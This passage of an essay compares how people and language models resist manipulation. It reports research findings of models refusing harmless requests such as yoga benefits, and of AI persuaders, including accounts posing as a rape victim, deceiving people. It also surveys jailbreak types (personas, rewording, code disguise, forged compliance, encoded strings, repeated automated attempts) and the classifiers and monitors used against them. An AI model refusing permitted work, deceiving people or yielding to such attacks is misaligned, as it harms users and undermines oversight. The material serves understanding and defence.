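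A model tends to continue the text already in its reply, which keeps ordinary answers on topic but can lead to harmful output at any point. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a long refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful, so protecting a longer opening would not be enough.

Other training methods have made refusals less dependent on their first words. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages made models suppress harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens as standard training did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request and a decision before replying. Most of the effect of its safety training appeared in the assessment, and changing the decision made the reply safer or less safe accordingly. The dependence on opening words therefore comes at least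 partly from how developers train models.

People also find it awkward to go back on what they have started. But a clerk who says "of course" before hearing the whole request can usually still refuse, and few people would help with a crime just because they had begun their reply politely.

### Recognising harm and refusing to help

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average activations on harmful and harmless requests within each of 13 open models. In every model, they found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

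No comparable adjustment is known to remove a person's moral objections while leaving everything else intact. But researchers cannot edit a human brain nearly this precisely, so the lack of a human example is weak evidence that people are different.

Newer studies have complicated the finding. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that affect refusal independently. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks a model cannot do, and found a different direction for each. Strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, so the directions differed mainly in how the model refused. But when the researchers removed the safety direction, the model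 still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

A model also represents harm separately from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by changing each representation in turn. Changing the one for harm could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while changing the one for refusal tended to make it refuse without reversing its judgment of whether the instruction was harmful.

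In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to compare three kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns on Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the signals for harm and refusal in successful attacks.

| Jailbreak | Harm, before the answer | Refusal, before the answer | Both signals, during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| A reworded request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
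| A request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona result agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that a model in a role-play jailbreak still represents the request as harmful. Rewording and disguise seem to work differently, by keeping the model from representing the request as harmful until it has started to answer. The middle row is puzzling because the model answered even though the refusal signal was present. Evidently, a strong refusal signal does not guarantee a refusal.

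By the time the signals returned, the model was already committed to an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. Chua and colleagues trained models to link the two signals, so that recognising harm at any point would more reliably lead to refusal. This cut the average jailbreak success rate by more than three quarters on both models, without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

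People can also recognise harm and carry on. Many of Milgram's subjects sweated and trembled while they kept pressing the switches, so recognising harm without refusing does not by itself set models apart. These studies also do not show that a model's safety is only a filter on top of its knowledge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against that conclusion because researchers have located refusal only in particular models and settings, and safe behaviour involves more than refusing.

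Some inputs that can weaken a model's refusal have no obvious human counterpart, such as strings and rewordings that give a person no reason to agree.

### Conflicting norms without deliberation

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that language models fail differently from people because models cannot properly deliberate. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms sometimes conflict. A person can ask which norm matters more in the situation. Millière borrows an example from W. D. Ross, in which someone has to break a promise to prevent a serious accident. The promise still matters, but preventing the accident matters more.

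According to Millière, refusal training gives a model a collection of habits without a reliable way to weigh them. When a request triggers both the habit of helping and the habit of avoiding harm, the model follows whichever one the wording triggers more strongly. Training on new jailbreaks adds habits but does not teach the model how to resolve conflicts between them in unfamiliar requests.

A person would immediately doubt someone who wanted weapon instructions as a bedtime story. Millière argues that models can often spot such absurdities too when asked about them directly, so a failure to notice them doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks work. Millière adds that many jailbreaks use plausible stories. For example, a student might ask for help preparing for a debate when the help would consist of hateful propaganda. This request creates the same conflict even if the student is telling the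 truth.

Millière tested this argument on DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model sometimes noted a safety concern and then gave the harmful answer. In other cases it refused in its final answer but had already revealed the dangerous information in its reasoning. Millière concludes that real deliberation would require a model to notice the conflict between norms, judge how much each norm matters, resolve the conflict on principle and act on the result.

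These examples show that reasoning can fail to control an answer, but not how often, because Millière chose them to illustrate the problem. DeepSeek R1 is also an early reasoning model. The jailbreaks that Franco tested in 2026 rarely worked on Claude Fable 5, but those results don't show whether the model deliberated or had learned better habits.

### How often people deliberate

Millière accepts that people also act on habit, especially when they are tired, hurried or upset. Con artists exploit this by making a target choose quickly between helping a colleague and following a security rule. But Millière thinks people are much harder to fool than language models, because they can step back and consider what would happen if they said yes.

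He doesn't directly compare people with models, however, and the experiments on people are less reassuring. Most of the nurses who were only told about Hofling's telephone order said they would refuse it, but nearly all of those who received it started to obey. People evidently overestimate how much they would deliberate. Few nurses obeyed in Rank and Jacobson's version, in which they knew the drug and could talk to colleagues. Those conditions may have protected patients as much as a nurse's own ability to reason.

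Millière also expects training to help employees recognise conflicts and handle them better. The training in the San Diego phishing trial had little effect on how often people clicked. The trial is a poor test of careful moral reasoning, since opening an email hardly seems to require any, but it shows that people may rarely use their ability to deliberate.

Deliberation can also lead a person to give in, if someone else controls the facts or the standards they reason from. The American prisoner who remembered a starving man reasoned his way towards accepting that he was a spy, and Peter Reilly reasoned from a false test result towards a false confession.

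Even so, people's objections usually come from outside the conversation. Simms, the maintenance worker in Mount Washington, saw that the caller's instructions were wrong without needing a rule about telephone strip-searches. Evidence from encoded requests suggests that models, at least those of 2023, refused much less consistently when the form of a request changed.

### Whether reasoning makes a model safer

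If a lack of deliberation causes jailbreaks, giving a model more time to reason should help. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. As the models used more computation to reason, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, with some important exceptions. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, so the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement.

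Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit from extra reasoning in smaller open models. But when attackers could see the reasoning, extra reasoning made the models less secure. This fits Millière's observation that a model can reveal in its reasoning what it withholds from its answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most in models that already resist attacks fairly well.

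A model's reasoning seems to help it refuse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, altered the activations of a small reasoning model to try to reverse its refusals. They succeeded in 39% of cases when they kept the original reasoning and 70% when they removed it. When they let the model write new reasoning while they altered its activations, they reversed 94% of refusals, so reasoning can also lead a model towards a harmful answer.

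Models do not always use their reasoning to consider safety, and reasoning at length about how to do a task is no substitute for considering whether to do it. In one set of tests in *RAPO* (2026), safety made up 27.9% of the reasoning when models refused and 15.7% when jailbreaks succeeded. The share also shrank as attacks became more complicated. This is a correlation, and the danger might just be more obvious in easier attacks.

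Some small models become less safe when they reason. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports safety rates of 52.0% for Qwen3 8B with reasoning and 75.6% without it. The suggested explanation is that every step gives the model another chance to generate a reason to comply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in poorly trained reasoning models, internal signs of refusal remained strong through most of the reasoning and then dropped just before the answer. Better-trained models showed little or no drop.

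*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared training methods on the same three base models. One method trained the model to copy suitable answers, another added written safety reasoning to those answers, and a third trained the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to 2,000 jailbreak prompts and how often it refused 250 harmless but suspicious-looking questions.

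| Model and measure | Copied answers | Copied answers with reasoning | Learned preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmful answers | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, harmful answers | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless questions refused | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmless questions refused | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
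| Qwen3 8B, harmless questions refused | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Reasoning made the models better at recognising harmless questions but hardly changed their resistance to these jailbreaks. It helped much more on a second set of jailbreaks, where, for example, it cut Llama's harmful answers from 34.3% to 6.7%. Reasoning also spread the signal for refusal more evenly through the model's layers. No method met all of Nguyen and colleagues' goals, which included refusals that did not depend on a few components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers could easily correct.

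A model's stated reasons for refusing are weak evidence of whether it has deliberated. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared refusals from four pairs of models with and without reasoning, and the features of their wording differed by only 2.0 percentage points on average. Qwen3 32B mentioned ethics more often when it reasoned, but this did not hold for all the pairs.

Millière sees promise in deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written safety policies before they answer. He notes that o1, which OpenAI trained this way, still failed 28% of the time against the most effective jailbreaks in one test. Later results support his view that models need to reason specifically about safety, but they weaken any claim that language models cannot benefit from deliberation.

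### Images built to fool machines

The odd inputs that affect language models resemble adversarial images, an older problem in computer vision. These images contain small changes that make a program misidentify them, for instance by labelling a school bus as an ostrich. A person usually still sees the bus, which seems to show that people and machines have quite different weaknesses.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found some overlap between what fools vision programs and what fools people. They made images that fooled several vision programs and adjusted them for the early stages of human sight. People who saw the images only briefly made more mistakes. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the loss of accuracy at about 10% when people saw the images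 for 60 to 70 milliseconds. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that such images influence people.

Much larger effects are possible with different images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Small changes designed to fool ordinary vision programs barely affected their choices. Changes based on programs trained to resist such attacks led people to name a different animal about 90% of the time. These changes were larger than the ones used in that training, but much smaller than the usual difference between two natural photographs.

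Other experiments found little similarity between people and machines. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between the two fell almost to chance after the researchers controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often predict the label a machine would give, but this doesn't show that they would make the same mistake themselves.

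Even the 90% result falls well short of a jailbreak. The participants misidentified an animal after a glimpse, and nobody asked them to do something they thought was wrong. With more time they could have looked again, and mistaking a dog for a cat would not have made them more willing to help build a weapon. The experiments are evidence that people, like machines, respond to strange, carefully designed inputs, but they provide no evidence that such inputs can overcome a person's refusal.

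### False facts and truthful requests

In most of the human cases, someone deceived the victim about the facts. The strip-search caller posed as a policeman, Reilly's interrogators told him he had failed an infallible test, and phishers hide their identity. A jailbreak can also depend on a lie, as when an attacker falsely claims to own the computer he wants to break into. But many jailbreaks contain no false claim that would make the answer acceptable if it were true.

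A useful test is to suppose that everything the user says is true and ask whether the model should then help.

| Jailbreak | Would the answer be acceptable if the user's claims were true? | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim of permission | Often, if the possible harm is limited | A caller posing as a policeman |
| A harmful purpose reworded as an innocent one | Often | A phishing email that looks like office news |
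| Forged examples of the assistant complying | No, since earlier harmful answers do not justify another | A clerk copying colleagues who break a rule |
| An openly fictional role | No, if the instructions would work in real life | A student pretending to be hypnotised |
| A real answer to an easier request, then a harder one | No | The foot-in-the-door technique |
| Flattery | No | A confidence trickster's charm |
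| Encoded requests or meaningless strings | No, since they add no relevant claim | None |

Some jailbreaks fit both categories. A story about academic research is deceptive if the user presents it as real, but not if the user openly asks for fiction. Forged examples give the model a false record of the conversation, but the record would not excuse compliance even if it were accurate. The table also describes what the user claims, which may differ from what the model represents. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, a request disguised as computer code did not initially register as harmful, even though such a disguise can contain no false statements.

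When a lie makes an answer seem acceptable, the model may, like a deceived bank clerk, be using sound judgment on false information. But if nobody has lied, or the answer would be unacceptable even if the lie were true, the model has failed to refuse when it should have, and better information about the user would not help.

People also sometimes give in without being deceived. The Central Park teenagers knew their confessions were false, and many prisoners in China signed statements they did not believe. Milgram deceived his subjects into thinking the shocks were real, but this made the act look worse than it was. The teenagers and the prisoners wanted the pressure to end, whereas an encoded request gives a model no such reason to comply.

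## Unlimited attempts, resets and identical copies

People and models might be about equally easy to manipulate on a single attempt, but models might fail more often overall because an attacker can start a new conversation after each refusal. The attacker can also change one word, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer improves, which is impossible with a clerk who has already heard the earlier version. Companies run many identical copies of a model, so a prompt that works in one conversation will usually work in others, apart from some random variation in the answers.

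### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A technique that works only 2% of the time is still a serious threat if the attacker can try it 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

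| Attempts | 2% chance each time | 0.2% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 86% |

A model that is ten times as resistant takes about ten times as many attempts to jailbreak, which may not help much if a computer makes the attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that looks for dangerous weaknesses in AI systems. After a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the testers used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe.

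Some developers now measure resistance over repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests with adaptive attackers, in which a model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all n attempts. The card also reports results for indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the hostile text. Over 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 27.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. If all scenarios were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success per attempt would be about 2.1% against Sol and 0.6% against Astra.

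Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much easier than others. Suppose a technique always works on two of 100 requests and never on the other 98. Its average success rate is 2%, but an attacker who tries it a hundred times on each request will succeed with only two. The formula would wrongly predict success with about 87. An average rate alone therefore cannot show how much an attacker would gain by repeating a technique.

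Attackers also learn from failure. If a refusal reveals which part of the request triggered it, the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula will underestimate the danger. It will overestimate the danger if the company notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

Repeated attempts cannot explain jailbreaks that work the first time, as the persona jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues tested on open models usually did. Access matters more for a model like Claude Fable 5, on which Franco's persuasive rewrites rarely worked. The view that models differ from people only in how much access attackers have therefore fits the best-defended models better than the weaker ones.

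### Retrying on people

A telephone impostor can also try again, but mostly on different people, as the strip-search caller did. Anyone who refuses may warn colleagues or ring the police, so each failure can make the next attempt riskier. Every call also takes up the impostor's time.

Repeated attempts can still succeed against a growing share of a group. In the San Diego phishing trial, just under 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. Eight independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give 57%, but the emails varied so much in effectiveness that the close match is partly luck.

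### A human mind run as software

A thought experiment can separate the nature of the target from the attacker's access to it. If someone could scan a clerk's brain and run it as software, an attacker with the file could save the clerk's state just before the phone rings, try a story, and restore that state after a refusal, so that every call would seem to the clerk like the first. The attacker could also run a thousand copies at once, or start from a state saved when the clerk was exhausted.

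Writers on such "brain emulations" have worried more about who controls the computer than about how well the emulated person would resist persuasion. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued that the risks depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They thought emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could keep control of their computing power, and more destabilising if others could easily steal it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of emulated workers and treats the theft of a mind as a serious danger for them.

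Nobody has run a human mind as software, so whether it would resist attacks better than a language model is untested. The emulated clerk would probably give in eventually to a request that a believable lie could justify. All but one of the nurses in Hofling's hospital experiment started to obey on the first call, and if the last nurse could have been reset, a different story might well have worked too. The attacker would also control the clerk's telephone, so calling back on a known number would reach the attacker.

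The outcome is harder to guess for a request the clerk would refuse whatever the story, such as helping to build a weapon. If each attempt had a one in a million chance of success, a million independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, but if the chance were zero, no number of attempts would help. We can't tell these cases apart from everyday experience, because nobody has ever asked a person the same thing a million times and erased their memory after each refusal.

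Resets might protect the clerk from slow methods such as thought reform, which wore prisoners down over months. But if a call left the clerk wavering, the attacker could save that state and try many different next sentences from there instead of starting over. Attackers can do the same with a language model by returning to a promising point in a conversation.

The kind of message that worked would be as informative as the number of attempts. If the clerk gave in only to believable lies or unbearable pressure, while a model also gave in to encoded requests and meaningless strings, the two would have different weaknesses even though attackers had equal access to both.

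### How well AI systems persuade people

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems try to change people's minds. A model can talk to huge numbers of people at once, so its operator gets many more attempts than a human persuader does. But those people still remember the conversation and can leave it.

In one of the largest experiments, more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that participants' attitudes moved by about ten points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. The conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a single fixed message, depending on the model. Including many facts in answers made the models more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little.

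People were therefore responding largely to what looked like evidence, though it was not always good evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes four experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models with people, including professional canvassers and expert debaters. In conversations of 8 to 15 minutes, the models changed people's minds more than the human persuaders did. The debaters matched the models only after the researchers coached them and limited the models to messages as short as the debaters' own. Part of the models' advantage may therefore come from how much they can write and how quickly.

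One of the four experiments measured what people did as well as what they said. Models were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children. But the donations were fractions of a pound, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could persuade someone to give up their savings.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the researchers' accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. The accounts sometimes posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim, so deception may have contributed. The forum's users also came to hear opposing arguments, which makes them easier to persuade than most people.

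Simon thinks the main obstacle to persuasion by language models in ordinary life is getting people's attention, because a persuasive model has no effect on someone who never talks to it. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but would hardly let it control voters. Linch puts current models somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader, based more on the apparent lack of large effects in the world than on the experiments.

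None of these experiments tested whether people can be made to do something they firmly refuse to do. Moving someone ten points on a political question is much less than getting a pharmacist to hand over a dangerous drug. But the results do show that one conversation can influence people without changing who they are or confining them. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

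### Protections inside and outside the target

Developers have built rough equivalents of the colleagues, pauses and call-backs that protect people from fraud. Most of them work outside the model itself.

| Protection | For people | For models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lessons about fraud | Further training against jailbreaks |
| Second opinion | A colleague who hears the request | Classifiers that screen requests and answers |
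| Delay | Hanging up before deciding | Holding back an answer while another system checks it |
| Verification | Calling a known number | Checking who the user is before granting access |
| Memory | Staff who recognise and report a caller | Monitoring and account bans |

Training seems to help models more than it helps people. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real improvement is probably smaller, because OpenAI generates many of the test prompts by having other models attack its earlier models. The phishing lessons in San Diego had little effect. Employees can ignore their lessons, whereas developers can repeat a model's training as often as they like.

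A classifier is more like a colleague who listens to every call. OpenAI uses a fast one to pick out conversations about dangerous biology or cyberattacks, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's activations. If they detect signs that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses its output until a separate check is complete. The monitoring and the delay are both compulsory, so they can stop a harmful answer even when the attacker's story has worked on the model.

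Classifiers also make mistakes. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary usually won't reach anything dangerous. As a result, honest users have more of their requests refused. When the research group SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards, the system refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

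Account bans instead reduce the number of attempts. The company can keep a record of refused requests that the model may not retain. An attacker with a 2% chance per attempt would succeed about 87% of the time in 100 independent attempts, but only 18% of the time if the company closed the account after ten. This protection is weak if the attacker can easily open new accounts. OpenAI can also make the model more cautious for an account that looks risky, without banning it.

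Permission checks address the false claims that attackers made easily in the Cisco Talos records. Under one OpenAI programme, people who defend computer systems apply for access and have their identity or organisation checked. GPT-6 Astra was given a set of tasks that involved demonstrating how a software flaw could be exploited. It completed 2.4% of them with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with the approved users' settings. Individual members must turn on stronger account security, which makes it harder for a criminal to use someone else's approved account.

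None of the outside protections is reliable for a model whose parameters anyone can download. The user can run it without classifiers, has no account to lose, and can cheaply train away its refusals. The developer cannot correct copies people have already downloaded.

### How much effort experts need

The UK AI Security Institute looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested. The time this took varied widely. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another leading system released six months later.

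These defences are uneven, which an average would hide. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes a model that took his team at the institute about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. He attributes most of the improvement to companies' spending on defences and little of it to greater general ability. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

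In 2026, some jailbreak attempts succeeded quickly, while others failed despite long effort. In May, The Star reported that the institute had got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice after about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which seems to describe the same test, reports that the method worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 describes universal jailbreaks in every round of the institute's testing before release, some of which took only hours to develop.

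Claude Fable 5 withstood longer testing. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Testing before release, including by governments and private companies, totaled thousands of hours. Anthropic still expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws, and the company added protections against them. One part of its automated testing used the equivalent of running a single Nvidia A100 AI chip for about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years. That figure counts only the computing power used by the model under attack, not by the attackers.

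These hours are a rough measure. Testers differ in skill, and they often have advantages that criminals lack. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased safeguards, internal policies and the reasoning of its safety monitors, and turned off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. A criminal would probably need longer. But the hours measure only the time it takes to find a jailbreak, and someone who learns of it afterwards may be able to use it in minutes. Confidence tricks spread in the same way, but a trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next, who has a different temperament and experience.

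### The export order of June 2026

One finding can affect every copy of a model, as the US government's response to the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 showed. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported that the government cited national security. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations.

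The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It did not require Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later added that all the other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public record is mostly Anthropic's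 account.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. According to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the government lifted the controls after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns.

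Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Identical copies also help the defender. Anthropic could put the new classifier in front of every copy of Fable 5 it ran, while McDonald's relied on each manager to remember a line in a training manual.
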